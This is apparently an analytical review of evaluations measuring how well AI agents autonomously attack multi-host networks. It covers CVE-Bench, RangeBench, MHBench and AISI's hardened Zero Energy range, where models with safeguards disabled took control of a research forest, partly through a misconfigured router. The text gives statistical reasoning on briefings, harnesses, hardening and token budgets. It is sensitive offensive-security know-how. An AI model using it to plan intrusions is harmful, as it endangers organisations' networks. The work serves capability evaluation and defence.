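*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o in three harnesses on 40 web applications with critical flaws, repeating each test five times. The agents were tested both with and without a short public description of the flaw. According to the results section, they exploited up to 25% of the flaws with the description and 13% without it. The introduction gives 13% as the best rate with the description, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

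The description seemed to hinder AutoGPT, the harness with the highest success rate over five attempts. The agent did better without the description because it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. In a payroll system, for instance, the public description concerned a flaw on an inner page, but the login form had another that was much easier to find. The scoring accepted any successful attack, so the comparison of known and unknown flaws may partly be a comparison of a hard flaw with an easy one.

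Newer models may also recognise these flaws without being given the descriptions, which have been public since 2024. Withholding a description doesn't make a flaw unknown to a model that already learned about it in training.

Liu and colleagues measured separately how much it helps agents to know a flaw's location and its type, using 15 web applications with 110 flaws. Agents received the application's address alone, the address and a list of vulnerable pages, or both of these and the type of flaw on each page. The list of pages raised success by up to 22 percentage points. Adding the type of flaw brought smaller and less consistent gains. GPT-5.5 succeeded 16.1% of the time with only the address and 33.0% with all the information.

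A flaw's location also mattered when agents had no help. GPT-5.5 found 35% of flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. On these applications, how well a flaw is hidden may matter more than what kind of flaw it is.

RangeBench extends this kind of test to whole networks. The agents attacked the same ranges with three different amounts of information. Each model had one run per range at each information level, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour.

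| Model | Entry address and goal only | Plus a map of the network | Plus services, known flaws and required credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The map added only 2 to 5 percentage points, while the final package of information added 17 to 36. For all four models, the gain from the final package exceeds the deliberately cautious 16-point error margin that Jiang and colleagues calculate for paired comparisons on RangeBench. Finding and identifying weaknesses was a much bigger obstacle for these agents than not knowing the layout.

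But the final package includes passwords the agent would otherwise have to find, which removes some credential problems from the task completely. It also names each software flaw, which may remind the model of an attack it saw in training. The experiment can't show how much each contributed to the gain. Liu and colleagues' test of fuller briefings on their multi-host ranges has the same limitation.

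RangeBench also includes a controlled test of irrelevant hosts on a working network, which the studies of noise seemed to lack. Each attack route appears in four versions, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. The extra machines play no part in the attack. Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 60.8% in the smallest version to 50.2% in the largest, and the other three models also lost about 10 points, even though the agents knew which flaw was on which target. Much of the drop may come from the time limit, because Kimi-K3's median run grew from 33 minutes to 57, close to the one-hour maximum.

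### Swapping the weakness on a fixed network

None of these tests replaces one kind of weakness with another. Most of MHBench's networks came from a program that, for each move between hosts, randomly picked either a software flaw or a misconfiguration, such as a password in plain text. The program also randomly chose the number of sub-networks, the connections, the hosts and the location of the goals, so any two of these networks differ in much more than the kind of weakness.

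Random choices could still reveal an average effect across enough networks, but Singer and colleagues compared attack systems rather than kinds of weakness. Their results would also make the comparison difficult, because Incalmo's success rate is already near the maximum and the harness handles many of the steps that differ between kinds. When the model decides to attack a host with a known flaw, the harness looks up a suitable attack and runs it, so the model doesn't have to remember or construct one.

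In a smaller but more informative experiment in the same paper, Singer and colleagues replaced Incalmo's ready-made tools with Claude Sonnet 3.5, one task at a time, on three fixed networks. The model showed promise at four of the five tasks: scanning, moving between hosts, gaining administrator rights and copying data out. The remaining task was searching a host for files and passwords. When the model had to do all five tasks itself, it failed on all three networks.

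This suggests that finding credentials was harder for Sonnet 3.5 than exploiting known flaws. The evidence is weak because the model had at most ten interactions per task. That limit would hinder a long search through files more than an attack that takes a few commands.

RangeBench comes closest to changing the flaws while keeping the network the same. It places 287 different chains of flaws on only five basic layouts, an average of about 57 per layout. But every chain is built around known software flaws, and Jiang and colleagues do not compare success by type of flaw. They also kept only the roughly 62% of candidate ranges that an AI agent had already solved with written instructions for each attack. If some types of flaw are especially hard to exploit from inside a network, this selection would have removed many of the ranges that contain them.

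No published experiment appears to vary only the kind of weakness in a network of several hosts. Such an experiment would need several examples of each kind, such as several software flaws and several reused passwords, because weaknesses of the same kind also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's success rate has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across weaknesses of the same kind. With one example of each kind, the measured difference between two kinds would typically be off by about 42 points, even after thousands of runs. With 20 examples of each, the typical error would fall to about 9 points.

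## Do hardening, an unplanned route and the starting position matter?

Most of the ranges described so far have weak security and a planted attack route, so a high score on one may only show that an agent can follow a planted route. AISI built its Zero Energy range to remove both advantages. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report on the range, describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit an attack path without human help. The builders planned the network around likely threats, had its security design reviewed and did not plant a route.

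Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) says the network has three separate Active Directory forests: one for general corporate work, one for managing the network and one for research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained set of these with its own administrators. An intruder who takes over the corporate forest therefore doesn't automatically control the research one.

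The network also has several security controls. Single sign-on lets staff reach many services with one managed login, which leaves fewer passwords to steal. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, so their logins shouldn't be on ordinary machines. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, which makes it hard to alter or read. Endpoint protection on the hosts blocks programs that look malicious.

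Each agent started on an attack machine connected to the network but had no login. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest. To prove it had done so, it had to recover the main administrator's password in the scrambled form that Windows stores. AISI gave the agents no guidance beyond this objective and no internet access.

### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models on the range, all with their cyber safeguards disabled. The table adds the medians that Zorz gives.

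| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median tokens | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 73.1 million | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | – | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

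AISI had expected the range to last. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the models got through it the first time AISI tested them. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long.

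As well as using known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Their work drew on network protocols, the inner workings of operating systems, and cryptography. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving.

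That is probably right, but the earlier ranges are a poor comparison, because an agent that can finish a range with stolen passwords and known flaws doesn't need to do original research. Some earlier models might have tried it if they had needed to. GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence, because it attempted the same network and failed.

### Five differences from The Last Ones

Comparing Zero Energy with The Last Ones, AISI's older and weakly defended company range, does not isolate the effect of hardening, because the results come from different models. The best result reported earlier on The Last Ones was six complete runs out of ten, by a version of Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve runs on Zero Energy. If the difference were due to the ranges alone, better security and the removal of the planted route would have raised success by 40 percentage points.

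The obvious explanation for this result is that the newer models are better, but the two networks also differ in size, structure and goal. The goal in The Last Ones is to get data from a protected database, while in Zero Energy it is to take control of a forest. The comparison therefore changes at least five things at once: controls, route, goal, size and model. If each had only two settings, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the comparison covers two of them.

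Thesis9 reports that AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder but can't precisely quantify the difference. Running the same models on both ranges would help show how much harder Zero Energy is as a whole, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the missing route.

### What the result says about hardening

The result shows that these controls weren't enough to keep out either Astra model when nobody was responding to alerts, but not how much they slowed the models down. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours, and it might have taken two hours or fourteen on the same network without the controls.

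*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* appears to conflict with this result. In that study, AI defenders hardened whole networks, and the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, then captured nothing in eight sessions. Those sessions used MHBench networks and had a one-hour limit. If AISI had stopped every run on Zero Energy after five hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored 0 of 12, and the hardening would have appeared to stop every attack. The two studies also used different models, and some of the defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had made the servers unreachable, which a working company can't do.

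Zero Energy's controls probably affect some kinds of attack much more than others. In several earlier ranges, agents made most of their progress with passwords that worked on many machines or with an administrator's login left where they could find it. Zero Energy's single sign-on and dedicated administrator workstation are meant to prevent this. They might completely stop an agent that often succeeds by finding passwords, but only slow down one that can discover new weaknesses. This could explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models, but AISI would have to run all three without the controls to find out.

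Time and cost can still reveal differences when the success rate is 100%. Both Astra models solved every completed run, but GPT-6 Astra took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra and cost about 2.6 times as much. An evaluator could use the same measures to compare Zero Energy with and without one control. The comparison would need many runs, because GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took only about a third of its median time.

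### Planted and unplanned routes

Builders plant a route so that they know the range can be solved, which makes an agent's failure evidence about its ability. Without a planted route, an agent may fail because it isn't good enough or because there is no way in. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, it couldn't have known which explanation was right. The Astra results show that Zero Energy has at least one route.

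A planted route also gives builders a list of steps, so they can credit an agent that gets halfway. Without one, they don't know in advance what counts as halfway. They could count machines taken or accounts gained, but an agent might take many machines without getting closer to its goal. AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are simply zero, so readers can't tell whether the model barely started or nearly finished.

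Success on an unplanned route is more convincing because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had written. It also can't benefit from puzzle designers' habits, such as leaving a password in a file that has no other purpose.

Removing a planted route should usually lower success, because the agent loses one way in. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of finding the planted route and, independently, a 30% chance of finding some other route. It succeeds 72% of the time with the planted route (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) and 30% without it, so its sensitivity to removing the route is −42 percentage points. On the same network, an agent that always finds another route would have a sensitivity of zero.

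Irregular's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra is the other large test without planted weaknesses. Each challenge in its FrontierCyber suite has a goal involving real, current software or hardware, usually a single product. Some challenges require finding a new flaw, and others can be solved by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic set-up. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

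GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on narrow tasks. In Irregular's short network-attack simulations, it averaged 94%, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. If an attack on Zero Energy were 20 such tasks in a row, GPT-5.6 Sol would finish about 29% of the time (0.94²⁰). It failed every attempt, which suggests that attacking the range requires something those tasks don't. The need to find an unplanned route could plausibly explain the difference, but so could the stronger controls, and AISI introduced both at once.

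On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long, multi-stage attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%, so it can sometimes carry out a long attack, and length alone probably doesn't explain its failure on Zero Energy. However, Irregular's scenarios are private, so we can't tell how their length compares with that of a 15-hour attack.

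### A better starting position than AISI intended

AISI meant the agents to start outside the company's network, break into one of the machines it exposes to outsiders, and attack the internal systems from there. But AISI misconfigured the range's router, and Zorz reports that the agents could make their connections appear to come from inside the network. This let them reach protected internal services, including the servers that manage accounts, without first taking over one of the exposed machines.

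AISI therefore treats the result as a test of "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold. This differs from the test AISI had planned, but it is still reasonable. Security teams often run such exercises because they expect an intruder to get in eventually and want to know what happens next.

The chance of success from outside is the product of two chances:

P(success from outside) = P(breaking in) × P(reaching the goal once inside).

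GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 suggests that its chance of succeeding once inside this network is high, but its chance of breaking in hasn't been measured. Its success rate from outside would be close to 100% if it can always break in, or about 20% if it can break in one time in five, and the Zero Energy results fit both equally well. The time and cost figures also leave out the break-in, so the $168 doesn't include the cost of getting past the company's outer defences.

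Even the second chance is uncertain, because "inside" can mean many things. The agents had good access to the network but no logins and no control of any company machine. An intruder who tricks an employee often has a working login but a computer that can reach only part of the network. In AISI's exercise on its own research platform, the models began with an ordinary researcher's account. A starting position includes at least what the attacker can reach and what it is allowed to do there, and an evaluator could vary these separately.

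AISI was right to report the mistake as a limitation. The weakness was in the equipment that connected the attack machine to the simulated company, so it may have no equivalent for an attacker on the public internet. But there is some merit in seeing the mistake as realistic, since real companies also misconfigure routers, and a range described as having no planned weaknesses will still contain its builders' errors. On this view, the agents found and used an unplanned weakness, which is what AISI wanted to test.

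Other results suggest that the starting position can matter a great deal. The early models that Singer and colleagues tested never got past the entrance to the Equifax copy, which was easy to attack from the inside. On RangeBench, with full information, Kimi-K3 finished 55.7% of all runs but about 75% of those in which it had taken the first machine, so starting with a foothold there might raise its completion rate by roughly 20 percentage points. The true gain could be smaller, because the ranges where it failed to take the first machine may be harder throughout.

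No published experiment appears to vary only the starting position on a network of several hosts. AISI's next version of Zero Energy should come close. According to Thesis9, it will test two positions separately, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. If nothing else differs between them, the difference in success shows how much the starting position matters. AISI would need to compare the two positions within the new version, because comparing the new outside start with the November runs would mix the effect of the position with the effect of any repairs made to the range in between.

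In the advice that followed, the NCSC's first priority is to reduce the number of systems exposed to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This is sensible, and it was standard advice long before Zero Energy. But the agents skipped the company's outer defences, so the range doesn't show how well those defences would have held.

### What was missing or switched off

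AISI lists several other ways in which Zero Energy differs from a real company. It tested only one version of the range, so no result shows the effect of any single difference. The effects in this table are inferences from how attacks usually work, not findings.

| Missing or switched off | Probable effect on success of adding it | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A team that responds to alerts | Lower | A 15-hour attack gives defenders time to notice it and shut it out |
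| Virtualisation-based security, a Windows protection that isolates some login secrets | Lower, or no change | It matters only if the agent's route needs those secrets |
| Patches from September 2026 onwards | Slightly lower | They fix some flaws, but not careless settings or flaws nobody has reported |
| Cloud services | Unclear | They add ways in, but also more systems to understand and more monitoring |
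| Real users | Higher | People reuse passwords, leave sessions open and fall for deception |
| Old, half-forgotten systems | Higher | They are often unpatched, and nobody watches them |
| More hosts | Unclear | A larger network has more ways in and more to search |
| Internet access for the agent | Higher | It could look up documentation and recently published flaws |

The response team is probably the most important item. The range's endpoint protection could block a program, but nobody would then investigate why the program was there. On the professional ranges in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, where sessions lasted more than four hours, the AI defenders that noticed the attacker did so within about two hours. Zero Energy's fastest solution took more than five hours. Those defenders didn't always stop the attacker they had noticed. Still, an agent that learns by experiment has to fail many times,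 and failed attempts are often what sets off alerts.

The NCSC reaches a similar view in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a blog post by Peter Haigh. According to KBY Technologies, the post describes such attacks as likely to be detectable. This is an expert judgement rather than a test result, since the range had no defenders to detect the attacks. Thesis9 notes that AISI draws no conclusion about whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network.

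AISI switched off virtualisation-based security because it worked badly with nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another). This is a problem for range builders in general, because protections that depend closely on the physical processor can be hard to reproduce on a simulated network. Virtual ranges may therefore tend to leave out the same few defences. Physical machines would avoid the problem but would cost more and take longer to reset between runs.

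The missing patches may matter less than they seem to. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the systems lacked at least ten weeks of fixes. The NCSC now wants internet-facing systems patched within hours, and by that standard Zero Energy was badly out of date. But the agents had no internet access, so they could have exploited a newly announced flaw only if they had learned of it in training or found it themselves. Many real companies are also ten weeks behind, so although the older systems made the range less secure, they may also have made it more typical.

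Users and old systems, by contrast, would probably make a fully lifelike company easier to break into. Zero Energy is also unusual because most organisations rely on cloud services, according to AISI, though it is hard to say whether this difference makes the network easier or harder to attack. An attacker who compromises a cloud login system may gain access to everything connected to it, but a large provider may spot an unusual login that a small company would miss.

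Adding users or old systems to Zero Energy couldn't raise GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, which is already at the maximum. Any effect would show up in its times, or in the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is at the minimum. Adding a response team could lower the Astra models' scores but not GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Some of the omissions made the test easier and others made it harder, so the 12 of 12 is neither an upper nor a lower estimate of success against a typical company. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", but it is referring to the models' abilities, because a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could take them further. The NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic security standards. It also warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably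 break into any hardened organisation.

### Irregular's "fully hardened targets"

Irregular and AISI seem to disagree about GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while AISI found that it defeated a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. If both organisations mean the same thing by "hardened", one of these findings must be wrong or depend on an unreported difference between the tests.

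"Hardened" probably means two different things in OpenAI's definition of Critical, its highest level of cyber risk. A model reaches this level if it passes either of two tests. The first is whether it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. The second is whether it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal. The first test is mainly about products, such as a browser or a phone, while the second can be about a whole organisation.

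FrontierCyber is closer to a test of products, and Zero Energy is closer to a test of organisations. An organisation can be secure even if each of its products has weaknesses, as long as no combination of those weaknesses lets an attacker reach anything important. It can also be breached when every product works as designed, if someone connected them carelessly. So a model could succeed against Zero Energy and still fail against the best-protected phone.

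A network also gives an attacker more chances. GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of FrontierCyber's challenges. If a company used ten products, each with an independent 38% chance of being compromised, an attacker who needed only one would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.62¹⁰). This overstates the advantage, because real attacks usually need several weaknesses in the right order. But it shows how a model can break into a network even if it fails against most of the products in it.

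One of Irregular's examples suggests what "fully hardened" may mean. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs programs from web pages, and used it to run its own code. The browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines such code, was off during the test. Irregular notes that a complete attack would need another flaw to get through the sandbox. A fully hardened browser would presumably have every such barrier in place.

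By that strict standard, Zero Energy wasn't fully hardened either. It lacked one Windows protection, recent patches and anyone to respond to attacks, and its router let the agents bypass the outer defences. AISI claims only that the range has stronger controls than The Last Ones and follows many recommended practices. A second reason the two findings are compatible is that neither organisation saw GPT-6 Astra beat a target with all its defences working.

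This reading is plausible but can't be confirmed, because Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened" or say how many such targets it tried. The phrase may refer to FrontierCyber's Elite grade, in which neither model solved anything. If so, the result rests on few challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges in total, and between 14% and 17% of those in each of the other three grades. Those grades must therefore contain roughly 200 of the 226 challenges, which leaves at most about 30 for Elite. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of 30 challenges would fail them all about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

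The grades are also predictions of difficulty, and they weren't very accurate. GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. An Elite label is therefore weak evidence that a target is well defended, although the zeros at that grade suggest it is harder than the rest.

Irregular's tests of evasion, or getting past security controls, are relevant to the main feature missing from Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on them and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The two models were far apart on Zero Energy, so skill at evasion probably doesn't explain the gap there. A response team might remove much of GPT-6 Astra's advantage, since it seems to be much better than its predecessor at research but no better at avoiding detection.

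## Do the effects hold across models, harnesses and budgets?

How much a network feature affects an agent's success depends on the agent. For example, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 63% on the challenges Irregular graded Easy to 30% on those it graded Medium, while GPT-5.6 Sol's barely changed, from 14% to 15%. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that the difficulty grade made no difference to success.

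Those challenges mostly involve single products, but the same thing can happen on a network. The attacker there is a combination of model, harness and budget, and changing any of the three can change which features matter.

### What a harness can take over

With ordinary commands, a model has to decide what to do next and also write every command correctly. Singer and colleagues' harness, Incalmo, separates these jobs. The model chooses among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or copying data out. It writes its choices as short programs, and conventional software with no language model carries them out. Three supporting services keep a record of the network, work out possible routes and maintain control of machines the agent has taken.

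Singer and colleagues designed Incalmo after reading the logs of failed attacks. On two networks, 47% to 90% of what the models did had nothing to do with the attack, such as trying to exploit services that had no weakness. In another 6% to 41% of cases, the models attempted something useful with the wrong commands. Records also grew unwieldy, with one run of 108 commands leaving the model 54,000 tokens of text to keep track of.

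The team then compared Incalmo with ordinary commands and with versions of Incalmo that had some parts removed. They ran five trials of each combination on each network, and counted a network as a success if the agent reached at least one target in any trial.

| Harness | Model | Networks with some success |
|---|---|---|
| Incalmo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
| Ordinary commands, best earlier system | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 |
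| Incalmo | Each of ten models | 6 to 9 of 10 |
| Incalmo | Smaller models, taken together | 9 of 10 |
| Ordinary commands | Larger models, taken together | 2 of 10 |
| Incalmo without the high-level tasks | Each of ten models | 0 of 10 |
| Incalmo without the model's access to the network record and route finder | Several models | 1 to 5 fewer than with them |

The first two rows differ only in the harness, and the difference between their results is one of the largest controlled effects in the literature on test networks. For these models, the harness also mattered more than model size. Small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 did better with Incalmo than much larger ones did without it.

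The version without high-level tasks is harder to interpret. Models could still consult the supporting services, but they had to build the attack from 19 small actions, such as reading a file or running a ready-made attack on a particular flaw. They failed on every network, even though they no longer had to write the attacks themselves, which suggests that putting many small actions in order was itself a serious obstacle. But Sonnet 4 had some success on two of the same ten networks when it could type any command, so the short list of actions may also have been a handicap.

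Differences between networks are hard to see with either harness, because 3 successes in 40 is close to the minimum and 37 is close to the maximum. Stricter scores leave more room for differences to show. Incalmo reached every target in only 9 of the 40 networks, even with its five trials combined, and at least half of the targets in 21.

The harness also changes where attacks fail. With ordinary commands, most attacks stopped at the point of entry, while the three failures with Incalmo came from not scanning again once inside. Incalmo probably also makes repeated machines matter less, because a model using it can write one loop that copies data from all 48 databases in the Equifax network, whereas a model using ordinary commands has to keep track of a much longer series of steps.

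Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was a partner in the research, cautions that some of Incalmo's tools were built with these scenarios in mind. The 37 successes therefore partly reflect how well the harness matches the weaknesses in the range. Its advantage could be much smaller on a network with different weaknesses.

A specialised harness does not always help either. Liu and colleagues gave PentestGPT-V2, a recent system designed for this kind of work, the cases in which every agent had failed to follow the trail from the company wiki. With the same tools, instructions and budget as the others, it also failed to search properly for the next set of credentials. Incalmo helped on MHBench because it took over tasks that were blocking the models, but PentestGPT-V2 apparently did not take over the credential search that was blocking them here.

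### What newer models changed

Singer and colleagues used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The weakest barely started the attack when they had to use ordinary commands. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.5 explored its own attack machine, decided the environment was too restricted and gave up before finding the target network.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, succeeded on the Equifax network with ordinary tools in two of five trials. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) notes that the model immediately recognised the published flaw at the entrance and wrote a working attack without looking anything up. Yet it made no meaningful progress without the Incalmo harness on five of the nine networks that Anthropic tried. The new model made the harness unnecessary on some networks but not on others, so the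 harness's effect depends on both the model and the network.

By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was capturing every flag in four of the smaller MHBench scenarios with standard tools. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* ran it in CAI, an open-source harness. Singer and colleagues had earlier run Sonnet 4 in CAI, and it took nothing from any of ten networks. In one run it found the web servers, tried three unrelated attacks and stopped. CAI had changed between the two studies, so the improvement isn't all due to the model, but the changes to CAI seem unlikely to account for most of it.

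The scores in the two papers can't be compared directly, because the networks, time limits, flag positions and scoring differed. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* measures the share of flags captured, while Singer and colleagues measure whether an agent reached any target in five tries. Opus 4.6 captured 41% of the flags, but it captured at least one flag in six of the eight scenarios, or 75%. We can't tell from either figure whether Opus 4.6 with standard tools is better or worse than Sonnet 4 with Incalmo. That would require running both on the same networks with the same scoring.

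In a single study on the Dante training network, Opus 4.6 found 14 flags whether it worked alone or directed a group of independent agents. Opus 4.5 found 8 alone and 6 with a group, and the small model alias2-mini found 1 as part of a team. The choice of model seems to have mattered much more than how the agents were organised. The evidence is rough, because Opus 4.5's score of 8 is the best of ten runs, eight of which failed early through technical faults. This finding does not contradict the Incalmo result, because adding more agents is a much smaller change than giving a model software that carries out its decisions.

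### How the budget changes the answer

Evaluators also choose how long an agent may keep trying. On its two older ranges, AISI found that progress rises with the logarithm of the token budget. For the number of steps completed, this means roughly

steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens),

where a and b depend on the model and the range. Multiplying the budget by ten adds b steps, and doubling it adds about 0.3b. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to about 16, which works out at slightly less than two extra steps for each doubling.

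There is less evidence for larger token budgets. For four of the models it plotted, AISI averaged 10 to 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five runs beyond that. AISI first reported no plateau, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a later paper by its staff, found that only three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one. The logarithmic rule seems to describe agents that are neither stuck near the start nor close to the end.

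A small token budget can also create a floor effect. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a budget of 10 million, the full-completion rate would therefore be zero for every model, and making the range harder could not lower it.

In the same work, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task scales with the time a skilled person would need, to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1. If this also held for features added to a network, one that doubled the human time would multiply the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2. AISI measured this across different tasks, not altered versions of the same one, so the figures are only a guide. They suggest that, under a fixed budget, features that make an attack longer will hinder agents most.

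An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose an agent always finishes a plain network eventually and needs between 10 and 30 million tokens, with every amount in that range equally likely. One added feature, such as many irrelevant hosts, raises the amount it needs by 10 million tokens. A different feature prevents half of all runs from ever finishing and leaves the others unchanged.

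| Token budget | Plain network | With the delay | With the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 million | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 30 million | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 million | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With a budget of 20 million tokens, the delay looks twice as harmful as the block. With 30 million they look equally harmful, and with 40 million the delay has no effect. Evaluators using these three budgets could therefore reach different conclusions about which feature matters more, even if each made thousands of runs.

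The irrelevant machines on RangeBench may have mainly delayed the agents. If so, a three-hour limit might remove most of the loss they caused, but Jiang and colleagues did not report testing this.

A delay can still matter in practice, because the attacker has to pay for more tokens and defenders have more time to respond. But it is a different kind of protection from a block, and a success rate measured at only one budget can't show which of the two a network feature provides.

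A larger token budget also helps some models more than others. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, models from November 2025 kept improving with 10 to 50 times the usual token budget, while older models gained less. More tokens might therefore let a newer model work through a delay that an older one never overcomes. AISI could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the harness, which condensed old parts of the record so that a run could continue.

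### Open-weight models on the same network

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are another way to test whether results hold across agents. In July 2026, AISI compared two of them with closed models from the leading companies. Each model attempted 70 narrow tasks five times each, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and The Last Ones ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

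| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

Both open-weight models fell further behind on the network than on the narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks and kept pace with it through the first 11 steps of The Last Ones, but then it stalled while Opus 4.6 continued. So moving from small tasks to a full network reduced GLM-5.2's performance more than Opus 4.6's. An evaluator who measured that drop with Opus 4.6 and applied it to GLM-5.2 would have overestimated GLM-5.2.

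AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks, although it saw broadly the same pattern on its other ranges. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so GLM-5.2 might get past step 11 with a harness that suits it better. Token budgets also differed between the ranges and the tasks. AISI's overall estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months describes mid-2026 and predates the Astra models.

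Runs with the same token budget can differ widely in cost. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. An agent with a 1% chance of completing a network in each run would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 independent runs (1 − 0.99⁷¹ ≈ 0.51). A feature that seems to stop a cheap model in ten runs may therefore not stop someone who can afford hundreds of runs.

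### The same effect at different skill levels

Because percentage points shrink near the floor and ceiling, log-odds give a fairer comparison between strong and weak models. If p is the chance of success, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a feature lowers every agent's log-odds by 2. This multiplies the odds of success by e⁻², or about 0.135.

| Success without the feature | Odds without it | Odds with it | Success with the feature | Drop in percentage points |
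|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.135 | 12% | 38 |
| 99% | 99 | 13.4 | 93% | 6 |
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.0028 | 0.3% | 1.7 |

Ten or twelve runs would often reveal the drop for the first agent but rarely for the other two. An agent with a 93% success rate succeeds in all 12 runs about 42% of the time, and an agent at 2% usually fails all 12 with or without the feature. AISI found that on Zero Energy, both Astra models solved every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, so a feature this strong could easily go unnoticed there with all three.

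Strong agents can have near-perfect success rates even on a small token budget. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest narrow tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. When this happens, only a harder network can reveal differences.

Using log-odds changes the interpretation of at least one published result. The full briefing that helped GPT-5.5 on Liu and colleagues' multi-host ranges also helped the five other agents they tested, but by very different amounts. The briefing isn't a feature of the network, but it makes the same networks easier for every agent. The rates are averages over three attempts, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

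| Model and harness | No briefing | Full briefing | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31.7% | 46.3% | 14.6 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 15.0% | 30.1% | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 11.4% | 14.7% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
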